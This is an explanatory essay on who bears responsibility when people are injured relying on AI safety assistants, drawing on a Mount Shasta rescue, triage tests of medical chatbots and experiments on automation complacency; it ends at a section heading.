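# Who is responsible when someone is injured while relying on an AI safety assistant

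## What an AI safety assistant is, and what being responsible can mean

An AI safety assistant is software that warns a person of danger, helps the person avoid it, or advises whether something is safe, while the person still makes the decision or has to supervise. Examples include a collision warning in a car, a system that steers while the driver watches the road, and a chatbot when someone asks it whether a chest pain can wait until Monday. Such products can prevent harm. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites two analyses of police-reported collisions in which forward collision warning, an alert that sounds when a crash is imminent, reduced crash rates. But these products sometimes fail, and when a failure leads to an injury, the user may blame the product, the maker may say the user was told to stay alert, and an employer may make both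 arguments.

Some of that disagreement concerns facts. Some of it comes from the word "responsible", which has several meanings that people slip between without noticing.

### Three kinds of assistant

The most useful way to distinguish safety assistants is by how much they leave to the person. A warning device leaves nearly everything to the person. It measures something, such as smoke or the distance to the car ahead, and gives a signal when the measurement passes a threshold. The person then has to judge whether the signal is right and act. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes these two-state devices as the simplest intelligent systems and the most widely used decision aids, with examples from cockpits, control rooms, medical equipment and homes.

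Driver assistance software does part of the driving by steering, braking or accelerating, but the driver must supervise it throughout, so the driver's task shifts from doing to watching. Researchers call it shared control when a human and a machine decide or act jointly, and supervisory control when the human sets the goal, monitors the machine, and steps in only if necessary. Driver assistance has elements of both. On an empty motorway, what the driver does is close to supervision, but the driver still has the duties of someone driving.

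A conversational assistant gives advice in words and leaves the decision to the person. The person usually has to supply the facts too, so the answer depends on what they typed and what they left out. Almost half of US adults reported using generative AI chatbots by June 2026, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Few general chatbots started out as safety products, but one becomes a safety assistant for the length of a conversation when someone asks it about a rash or a mountain route.

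A single product, such as a new car, may warn, steer and answer questions, so when someone is injured, it matters which function they were using.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

When a kitchen smoke alarm stays silent during a fire, that is a miss, and when it sounds over burnt toast, that is a false alarm. The base rate is how often the danger occurs in the situations where people use the device, which here means how often something in that kitchen catches fire.

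Many alarms are false because the danger they warn of is rare, a base rate that people easily forget. If a family cooks 300 dinners a year and the alarm sounds at one dinner in fifty, the family hears six alarms a year. It may go decades without a fire, so almost every alarm it hears is false, even if the device would catch every real fire. Song and Wolfe point out the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings correspond to a real near-collision.

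Makers can reduce one type of error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, a paper on alarm use, describes the usual choice in safety work as the fail-safe approach, which means setting the threshold very low so that few critical events go unnoticed, and accepting many false alarms. To reduce both errors, a maker needs a detector that better distinguishes danger from harmless conditions. Douer and Meyer simulated two detectors for a factory inspection task. The weaker one flagged 69% of the defective items and wrongly flagged 31% of the intact ones. The better one flagged 87% of the defective items and 13% of the intact ones.

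Real failures are often harder to classify than those in the smoke alarm example. A warning can come too late to be useful. Song and Wolfe treat this as a timing error rather than a miss, though the result is almost the same for a driver with no time left to brake. A device can also stay silent because the danger is outside what it can detect. Forward collision warning, for example, responds to imminent collisions and cannot predict a hazard hidden behind an obstacle. The lack of a warning is still a miss in the sense used here, but it is not necessarily a product defect.

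### Acting on warnings and relying on silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways of responding to a warning system. Acting on warnings, which researchers call compliance, means responding when the assistant warns. Relying on silence, which they call reliance, means taking no precaution because the assistant has not warned. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) adds that people often rely on silence tacitly, for example by never considering whether there is a fire in the kitchen.

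People's responses to warnings and to silence can change separately. Drnec and colleagues report from earlier experiments that frequent false alarms make people act on warnings less or spend time verifying them first, while frequent misses make people monitor more and rely on silence less. One device can also improve people's response to warnings while encouraging them to rely too much on silence. In an on-road study described by Song and Wolfe, collision warnings made drivers respond faster when the gap ahead was short, but drivers also tended to follow more closely. Following more closely looks like relying on silence, though other explanations are possible.

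When someone is injured after an AI safety assistant fails to warn of a hazard, they have usually relied on its silence, because there was no warning to act on. Their protection then depended on their own checking, which they may have skipped because the device was quiet. But someone who looked carefully and saw nothing, or who had forgotten that the device existed, did not rely on its silence, even though a working alarm might have saved them.

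Conversational assistants complicate this slightly, because a chatbot that fails to warn usually says something reassuring instead, such as "this sounds like a strained muscle". In Douer and Meyer's experiments, a green square meant that the system had classified the item as intact, and they analyse a participant's trust in that square as reliance too. Trusting a chatbot's reassuring answer counts as reliance in the same way. The answer surely encourages inaction more strongly than silence does, since the person asked about this particular danger.

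An ignored warning raises the opposite problem. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) discuss the Swiss bank UBS, which reported losses of more than $2 billion from unauthorised trading in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. Although the warning looks decisive in hindsight, fraud detection systems produce a great many false positives, and Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign when they disregard a warning and something bad follows.

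Automation complacency and automation bias are two terms for relying too heavily on an assistant, and Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat them as overlapping. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than some standard requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Someone who meets that standard and still misses a failure is not complacent. Automation bias is letting an automated recommendation replace one's own search for information, which leads people to overlook what it omits and to follow it when it is wrong. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form, in which the user never consults easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the user knows of that evidence but follows the system anyway.

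### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish the meanings of "responsible", and *Hart on Responsibility* begins with that story. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers because that was his job. He claimed that winter storms were responsible for the loss of the ship, but the courts held him responsible for it. The word refers to a duty in the first case, a cause in the second, and legal liability, which a storm cannot have, in the third.

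*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to software and uses the categories of role, causal, legal and moral responsibility. Analysing injuries to people who rely on assistants requires a fifth category, felt responsibility.

Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that go with a position. For example, a driver has to watch the road, and an engineer has to test the brakes. Porter and colleagues add conditions for assigning such a duty fairly, including that the person can carry it out in practice. They call it unrealistic, for instance, to expect a human to take over instantly from an autonomous vehicle.

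Causal responsibility is about contribution to the outcome. Porter and colleagues apply a yes-or-no test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. A failed sensor and a driver who looked away can both be causes of the same harm. Douer and Meyer treat causal responsibility as a matter of degree, measuring how much of the outcome came from the human's own information and choices. Their scale runs from zero, where the system's output fully determined what happened, to one, where it made no difference. The graded version is more informative when the software handled most of the task, so "causal responsibility" has that meaning from here on.

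Moral responsibility makes blame fair. It usually requires control and knowledge, meaning that the person could have acted differently and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused it, but it is doubtful that he deserves blame. Porter and colleagues add that a person is to blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of a general standard of care for others.

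Felt responsibility is how responsible people judge themselves to be, which may not match their causal contribution. Douer and Meyer measure felt responsibility with a questionnaire and compare the answers with that contribution.

Legal responsibility, or liability, here means a duty to compensate for harm. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the most common basis for liability is negligence. The injured person must show that the other party owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered. Liability can also be partial under comparative fault, a rule that divides damages among the parties by their percentages of fault. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim who was 1% at fault for an injury worth $100,000 may recover $99,000.

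According to Porter and colleagues, causing the harm is necessary for both moral responsibility and liability, but sufficient for neither. So an investigator who finds that a driver's inattention was one cause of the harm has not yet found that the driver was at fault. People confuse cause with fault so readily that guidance from the English health service, cited by Porter and colleagues, advises those who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether.

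An invented case shows that a person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. Ana, a mountain guide, leads a client across a slope that an avalanche app rates as safe. Her company supplies the app and requires her to test the snow herself. She tests it properly and finds nothing wrong. The slope slides and the client breaks a leg. A technician at the app's maker had ignored a fault for two days, so the app showed an old rating under that day's date.

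Ana had role responsibility for the client's safety, and her choice of route helped cause the injury. She is not morally responsible, because she did what a careful guide does and could not have known that the rating was old. A negligence claim against her should fail for much the same reason, since she breached no duty. She may still feel responsible for years. The technician's neglect also helped cause the injury, fell short of what his job required, and was entirely avoidable, but he never hears of the accident and does not feel responsible.

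Now suppose Ana skipped the snow test because the app showed green. She has failed in her role, and one could argue that she is to blame and liable. Her company may also have to pay for her negligence, even if nobody in its office did anything wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It qualifies the rule that a party must have caused the harm to be liable, because the employee's act and breach count against the employer.

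### Who may have to answer

The user is the person who relied on the assistant. The injured person is often the user, but can also be someone else, such as Ana's client or a cyclist beside a car whose driver relied on a blind-spot warning light.

The maker designs the assistant or puts it on the market. One product may involve several companies. Nguyen and colleagues mention Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a model from OpenAI, and note that such companies can agree by contract how to share the cost.

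The operator is the organisation that puts the assistant to use, such as a hospital or a taxi fleet, and is often also the user's employer. The EU AI Act has its own terms for these parties, and *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) follows it in separating the "provider" of a system from its "deployer", which excludes people who use a system privately. The labels vary between sources, though, and in the scenarios that Nguyen and colleagues wrote, the deployer is the company that offers the AI system, while the user who prompts it is a separate party.

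A supervising professional, such as a doctor who reviews an automated recommendation, has a duty to catch the software's mistakes on behalf of someone else. Porter and colleagues warn that, because the nearest human is often the easiest to sue, this person can become a "liability sink" who bears the legal consequences of a failure that began much earlier in the chain of events.

The software itself is not on the list because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty or pay damages. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, 36% of the 199 mock jurors still assigned some of the fault to the AI when they had the option. A real court would have to assign that fault to someone else or to no one.

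Anyone who must judge such an injury, or prevent the next one, has to start with what the assistant did and what the person did. Next they have to consider the person's attention and, if the person stopped checking, find out why. Only then can they judge whether relying on the assistant was reasonable. Blame is a separate matter, because what people feel and say about fault may not match that judgment, and the law has its own rules for dividing the cost. Design comes last, because a better assistant has to address the problems found in the earlier steps.

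## Establishing what the assistant and the person each did

An investigation should begin with the evidence that will disappear first. With an AI safety assistant, that is often the software itself, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight. When Yamin, Kelly and colleagues returned to a health chatbot in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), the version another team had tested that January was no longer available to the public, and its maker had not disclosed the hidden instructions and safeguards that shaped its answers.

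### From logs to a timeline

The investigator preserves the logs, identifies the exact version of the software and builds a timeline. The investigator then asks what the assistant said or left out, what the person had told it, what the person could see without its help, and what each did next.

A car's logs include sensor readings, alerts, and the driver's steering and braking. A chatbot's logs are the whole timestamped conversation, plus any earlier conversations and settings that could have affected the answer. A screenshot of the worst sentence leaves out too much, and the model's name may not identify the exact software that gave the answer. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested three chatbots through their ordinary web pages and could confirm only the name on the screen. They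 had no access to the exact version, the hidden instructions or the safety settings, any of which can change without users noticing. The investigator therefore has to ask the maker for these details early.

Asking the assistant the same question again is a poor substitute for checking the log. Xiao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to each chatbot twice, about ten days apart. The two answers were clinically consistent for 94% of the questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85% with Grok 4.1. If an investigator asks the injured person's question a month later and gets sound advice, the injured person may still have received different advice.

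The timeline should rest on timestamped records, such as messages, call logs and photographs, with people's recollections filling the gaps. People remember selectively, even when they are being honest. A user may recall the assistant's reassurance but forget the caveat next to it, and a manager may remember a warning to staff that nobody else heard. It helps to take each person's account separately and mark the timeline entries that depend on memory alone.

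Omissions are harder to record than statements because the investigator has to write down what a competent source would have included, such as when to turn back or which symptom means going to hospital, and then check the log for it. With a warning device, the investigator has to find out whether the alarm stayed silent or sounded and nobody heard it.

The person's own messages need the same care, since a missing detail can change the assistant's answer. Hindsight is the main risk in working out what the person could see unaided, because a hazard looks obvious once someone has been hurt. It helps to visit the place at the same hour and check weather records. The last step is to establish what the assistant and the person each did next, which shows whether the advice made any difference. If a chatbot tells a man to rest at home and he drives to the hospital anyway, the advice was bad but it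 did not delay his treatment.

### The Mount Shasta rescue

Reports of a rescue on Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot volcano in northern California, are detailed enough to try this. Three novice hikers spent a night stranded there at the end of August 2026. They told a sheriff's deputy that they had relied heavily on Google's chatbot Gemini for their route and packing, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026). They had also used YouTube and a smartphone app, according to FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways*, which follows the US Forest Service's account. ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026) gives the sheriff's account. Together, the three articles give this timeline for Sunday, 30 August.

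| Time | What happened | What the hikers could tell unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. | They left camp at 8,400 feet with food and water for eight hours. | The summit was almost 5,800 feet above them. |
| 1 p.m. | At about 11,000 feet they debated turning back, and went on. | Ten hours had passed and they had gained less than half the height. |
| 3 p.m. | At about 12,800 feet one group of climbers advised them to turn round and another encouraged them to continue. | They did not feel great, as they later said. |
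| 7 p.m. | They reached the summit, seven hours after the recommended turnaround time of noon. | It would soon be dark. |
| About 8 p.m. | They called for help. | They were high on the mountain with the light going. |
| Later that night | One of them fell at about 11,500 feet and injured a knee. | The hiker's headlamp was in a pack, to save its battery. |
| Midnight | They stopped at about 11,000 feet in Mud Creek Canyon. | They had no shelter and too little warm clothing. |

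Rangers reached them at 9:30 the next morning. Attempts to lift them out by helicopter failed because of strong winds, so they walked down with the rangers.

Even this timeline has inconsistencies. In the Forest Service account, the phone the hikers used for navigation died, they strayed far from the route, and then they called 911. In the sheriff's account, they called to ask for directions and strayed afterwards. The order matters because, if they got lost after the call, what the dispatcher told them may have contributed. The climbing speeds also look odd. The hikers gained about 260 feet an hour for ten hours and then 900 feet an hour for the next two, so one of the times or altitudes is probably wrong, unless they rested for a long while before 1 p.m.

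The reports attribute two pieces of bad advice to Gemini. The sheriff's office said Gemini had recommended far less food and water than the group needed. The hikers also told rangers that it had recommended simple carbohydrates over fats, because fats take too long to digest. That is fairly ordinary advice for a day of hard exercise, but fat carries more energy for its weight, which matters if the hike runs into a second day.

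The hikers planned for an eight-hour climb, but it took sixteen hours. None of the reports explains where the eight-hour estimate came from, so we can't tell whether Gemini's advice on quantities was a mistake. If the hikers gave Gemini the estimate, its quantities may have been about right for the trip they described, and its failure was not questioning the estimate or suggesting a reserve. If Gemini supplied the estimate, it made the most serious error in the plan. The estimate could also have come from YouTube or the app.

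The decisions on the mountain are easier to assign. By 1 p.m. the hikers had been walking for ten hours with food for eight, which was better information than any chatbot could have given them at home. They kept going then, and again at 3 p.m. after one group had advised them to turn round. They also depended on a phone for navigation. Before setting out, they could have read the U.S. Forest Service's description of the Clear Creek route, which they took. It says the route has no established trail to the summit and warns that people die there, although it is considered the easiest way up. Nobody has reported whether Gemini's answers mentioned any of this, or the noon turnaround. If they left out the turnaround time, that may have mattered more than the food.

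The knee injury is only weakly linked to the packing advice. The hiker fell at night with the headlamp packed away, and more food would not have helped them see. Hunger and thirst may have slowed the group or made a stumble more likely, but they were on the slope in the dark because they reached the summit late.

Officials weighed this differently. The sheriff's office called the reliance on Gemini a "critical misstep". Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, told Jefferson Public Radio that the information "wasn't terrible" and that the hikers had poor mountain sense and made bad decisions. The hikers said, "We relied too much on AI rather than our own critical thinking." Their statement is much better evidence of how they felt afterwards than of what Gemini told them. The news reports do not include the conversation, the version of Gemini or the hikers' questions. ABC News asked Google for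 comment and reported no reply.

Meyers described two other incidents from 2026, the first year he had seen visitors get into difficulty with AI. One visitor carried a very bad AI-generated map, and a woman camped in a prohibited area because, she said, ChatGPT had told her she could. Both are simpler than the rescue, since anyone can compare a map with the ground or a campsite with the rules. The same is true of the incident in OECD's *Google Maps AI Error Endangers Hiker on Mount Fromme* (2023), in which a hiker in Canada followed a trail on Google Maps that did not exist.

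Hikers on Mount Shasta were descending late and following bad directions before people used chatbots for directions, though. MyRCNS's *Three hikers rescued after cold night lost on Mount Shasta* (2020) describes hikers in the same Clear Creek area who saw that they would not get down before dark and changed their route after a Google search showed what looked like a faster way. An investigator who wants to blame the chatbot has to consider whether hikers in this situation would also have got into trouble using a search engine.

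### Finding out whether a failure was typical

If the Shasta hikers saved their conversation and it contains a dangerous answer, the investigator would want to know how often Gemini answers that way. A maker can find an error through testing if it appears in most answers to a common question, but an error in one answer out of a thousand is much harder for anyone to foresee.

An investigator with access to the same version of the assistant can send the person's exact messages many times in fresh conversations, then change one detail at a time. A few reruns prove little. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that ten reruns will all produce safe answers. It takes 59 reruns to bring that chance below 5%.

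Without such access, published tests are the next best evidence, if they resemble the case closely enough. The best-known one tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues ran the test within days of the launch and reported it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Clinicians wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The team varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message mentioned an obstacle to care, and whether it reported family or friends playing down the symptoms. This gave 16 conditions for each of the 60 cases, or 960 responses.

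Three doctors had set the correct advice for each case on a four-step scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. For half of the cases, which the paper calls edge cases, they accepted two neighbouring answers. In the other half, ChatGPT Health gave the correct advice for 93% of semi-urgent cases and 77% of urgent ones, but only 48% of emergencies. In the remaining 52% of emergencies, it advised less urgent care than the patient needed.

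ChatGPT Health got 35% of the non-urgent cases right. This figure is easy to misreport because the abstract lists it in a sentence about failures. In the other 65%, ChatGPT Health advised more care than the patient needed, but it never sent a patient to the emergency department.

The 52% represents 33 of 64 responses, all concerning either worsening asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma answer, ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The team also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. A reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) objected that the emergencies covered only two conditions,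 and that the figure of 960 responses overstates the amount of testing because most of the variations hardly affect the answer.

So 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies in general. The separate results for each condition are more useful to an investigator. The tested version under-triaged 28 of 32 messages about worsening asthma, so the failure was typical of that version if the injured person had asthma like the test patient's. It under-triaged none of the 32 messages about a classic stroke, so a miss there would have been quite unusual.

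Family or friends who play symptoms down can sway the advice in borderline cases, but they did not make a missed emergency nearly twelve times as likely. The published odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) applies only to borderline cases and covers any shift in the advice, upwards or downwards. The advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a statement from family or friends (13%) and 8 of 240 without one (3%). Dividing the odds directly gives about 4.5, and the published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 with a statement stayed within what the doctors accepted. In clear cases that needed urgent or emergency care, the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports slightly less under-triage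 with such a statement (13%) than without one (18%), though that difference could be chance.

Irrelevant details had a more striking effect in a scenario about a patient with suicidal thoughts. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results. An investigator who summarised the message and left out the normal results as unimportant would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

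### OpenAI's reply and the later tests

OpenAI disputed the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company also said it had built the service for conversations with follow-up questions and had given only a limited number of users access while it worked on safety. The objection has some basis, since the test messages included an instruction to choose one letter from A to D even if ChatGPT Health would normally ask for more information.

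*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much that format matters. In the first experiment, on the researchers' own asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency letter in none of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words, which favours OpenAI. The researchers then ran the original 60 cases through six newer models and found the opposite. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original wording and forced letter, and 50% when they answered a patient-style message freely. Adding a forced letter to the patient-style message lowered the rate to 21%.

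Much of the 50% may come from how the answers were scored. Every one of those free answers recommended care the same day, but the scale has no category for that, so the graders counted it as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many also told the patient to check for something and go to the emergency department if it was present. A real patient might do so and be safe, or might not bother.

Yamin and colleagues attribute the trouble mostly to the system's threshold for sending someone to hospital, a problem common to all alarms. They asked models for the probability of an emergency separately from their advice, and even GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, ranked the cases well. When they told it to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it sent about 50% more of the true emergencies to hospital, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Without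 any such instruction, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false alarms in 12% to 28% of the other cases. These are large improvements on 48%, but the emergencies were the same 64 messages about asthma and ketoacidosis.

Chatbots still underestimate urgency in tests on other cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies. When Xiao and colleagues asked high-risk breathing questions in July 2026, the under-triage rate ranged from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22% for Grok 4.1.

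OpenAI has since changed its products. In June it said that its free default model now matched its most advanced ones on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). On 23 July it began a wider US release of Health in ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2026, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*). The January results are therefore good evidence about someone who used ChatGPT Health in January, but weak evidence about someone who asked ChatGPT the same question in the autumn.

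### When the failure is in the exchange

Researchers wrote the messages in all of these tests. Real users decide what to mention and which part of the answer to believe, and a randomised trial shows how much can go wrong when they do. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios to treat as their own. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they normally would at home, which mostly meant a search engine or a trusted health website. Participants had to choose a course of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group supplied 600 responses.

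When the researchers gave the full scenarios to the models directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

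The conversation logs show where the information was lost. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so some of the loss occurred before the model had suggested anything useful. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the participant's first message left out important facts in 16 of them. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The rest of the loss occurred when participants received the right suggestion but did not use it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and the participants' final lists were hardly more accurate.

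Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean told Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, that the responses differed because the first participant had written "the worst headache I've ever had" and the second had not. A doctor would have asked how bad the headache was. The second participant knew, but probably had no idea that it mattered.

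The trial is limited because its participants were not ill or frightened, and because it ran in 2024 with models that companies have since replaced. OpenAI made the same point about an older version of ChatGPT in its reply to Riddle. Newer models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues leave open whether higher scores on medical tests will carry over to real users, and their results give some reason to doubt that they will. When they had a language model play the patient, it chose the right action in 57% of cases, and its results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong.

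That last finding means an investigator cannot use a simulated patient in place of the injured person's actual conversation. The log of that conversation shows whether the person mentioned the decisive symptom, whether the assistant asked about it, and whether the right advice was on the screen when the person decided to stay at home.

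## Why people stop checking: the experiments on complacency and automation bias

Investigators often find that the person relying on the assistant could have caught its mistake but did not. The driver had a clear view of the lorry ahead, or the nurse had the blood results one click away. Experiments since the late 1980s, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms, suggest that limited attention explains this better than laziness or blind trust. People shift their attention from a task that a machine seems to be handling to the tasks that still need them.

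### Why checking stops seeming worthwhile

Suppose a danger arises in one minute out of every 200, and a warning device catches 95% of dangers. Someone without the device will find a danger about once in every 200 checks, but someone with it has only the missed dangers left to find, about one in every 4,000 checks (1/200 × 1/20). Each check takes as much effort as before, and there is usually something else to look at. Someone who stops checking will probably suffer no harm for a long time, and every uneventful hour makes stopping look like the right choice. It may be the right choice, which is one reason some researchers object to calling it "complacency", a word that implies blame.

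Monitoring also gets worse with time, even when nothing competes for the person's attention, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites a review of jobs such as air traffic control and military monitoring in which performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes of starting. Lifeguards can start to miss things after five minutes. Sharpe and colleagues suspect a biological limit that motivation can shift only a little, but they accept that this is unproven and that experienced operators sometimes compensate for the decline.

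Tiredness and complacency can both make a person miss a danger, but in different ways. A tired lifeguard is still watching the pool but notices less, while a complacent one is doing something else because the drowning-detection camera is on. Most of the experiments below try to isolate complacency.

### The 1993 flight simulation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiment to show that people miss more failures because of complacency. Forty participants used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they had to steer a marker back to its target by hand, manage the fuel, and supervise an automatic monitor, all at the same time. The monitor was supposed to detect and correct engine malfunctions. When it missed one, the participant had to notice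 it on the gauges.

The researchers varied the monitor's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it caught. According to *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002), the monitor always caught 87.5% of malfunctions for some participants, always caught 56.25% for others, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the rest. Participants whose monitor switched levels noticed 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for those with a monitor whose reliability stayed constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

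The two constant groups did about equally badly, although one of them had a monitor that missed seven malfunctions out of every 16. So people can stop watching a machine even when it often fails. Average reliability cannot explain the result, because the changing monitor averaged about 72%, between the other two. People seem to stop watching when a machine behaves the same way for long enough that they no longer reconsider how far to rely on it. Prinzel connects this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which people accept an impression uncritically when little depends on it and fail to revise it later when a lot does. This idea fits the results, but other explanations might too.

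When supervising the monitor was their only task, participants noticed almost every failure, whether or not the monitor's reliability was constant. This is the best evidence that attention explains the failures they missed when they had other tasks. The failures were easy enough to see, and if participants had simply believed that the monitor never failed, they should have missed failures here too. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in a later experiment described by Prinzel, tested whether participants had missed failures because the gauges were off to one side. They moved the monitoring display to the centre of the screen, but participants still missed failures.

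The obvious weakness of the 1993 experiment is that its monitor missed one problem in eight at best and seven in 16 at worst. Few people would buy a car with a collision warning that unreliable. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore made the monitor fail only once in a half-hour session. About half of the participants who had all three tasks to do noticed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. Users of real products face rare failures, so this result is more relevant to most injuries than the 33%.

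### A null result, and drivers who did not take over

An earlier experiment tested for complacency and mostly did not find it. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students monitor a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these pairs but missed two, one in the first half hour and one near the end.

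The aid missed two pairs for each of the 20 students who used it, and they spotted 35 of those 40. Students without the aid spotted 36 of the same 40. On the first miss, the aided students took 28.2 seconds on average and the unaided students took 14.1. On the second, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference that could be chance. The gap narrowed because the unaided students slowed down, probably from two hours of searching the screen. The aided students hardly got faster, so the narrower gap doesn't show that they had learned to watch more carefully.

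Prinzel reports that Parasuraman and his co-authors explained the null result by the fairly short session and the students' having only one monitoring task. The first explanation is weak, since the session lasted two hours, as long as the four 1993 sessions combined. The second fits much better with the near-perfect detection in 1993 when participants had nothing else to do. Thackray and Touchstone suggest another reason. They had told the aided students that the computer would miss a few pairs and that backing it up was an important part of the job, and students in their experiments tended to take the role of controller seriously. The experiment could also easily have missed a moderate effect, since it had only 20 students in each group and two failures per student.

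Driving is closer to the situations in which people get hurt. De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999), in *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the automated highway system*, put 20 people in a simulator of a motorway on which cars drive themselves in close convoy. In one run the system failed, and the driver had to take control of the speed to avoid ending up a tenth of a metre behind the car in front. Only half took over. During automated driving, participants had lower physiological activation and reported less mental effort than when they drove themselves.

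Some of the other half may have seen the gap closing and expected the system to deal with it, since participants rated the emergency run as the riskiest of all. For an investigator, a driver who never looked up is a different case from one who watched and waited for the system to act, even if neither braked.

People can also keep using automation after they have had a chance to see it fail. In *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron (2019) describes an experiment by the engineer Victor Riley in which participants could hand a simple sorting task to a computer whenever they liked. Students used the computer just as much after it failed as before. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it the entire time it was failing.

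Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. Gawron summarises a study in which 40 students answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation, such as whether cash machines save time, and then supervised an automated monitor. Those who scored high for "complacency potential" missed more failures. But they were also worse at steering a marker by hand, without automation, and their scores correlated strongly with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. The automation questionnaire may therefore measure general absent-mindedness as much as attitudes to machines.

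### From the laboratory to accidents

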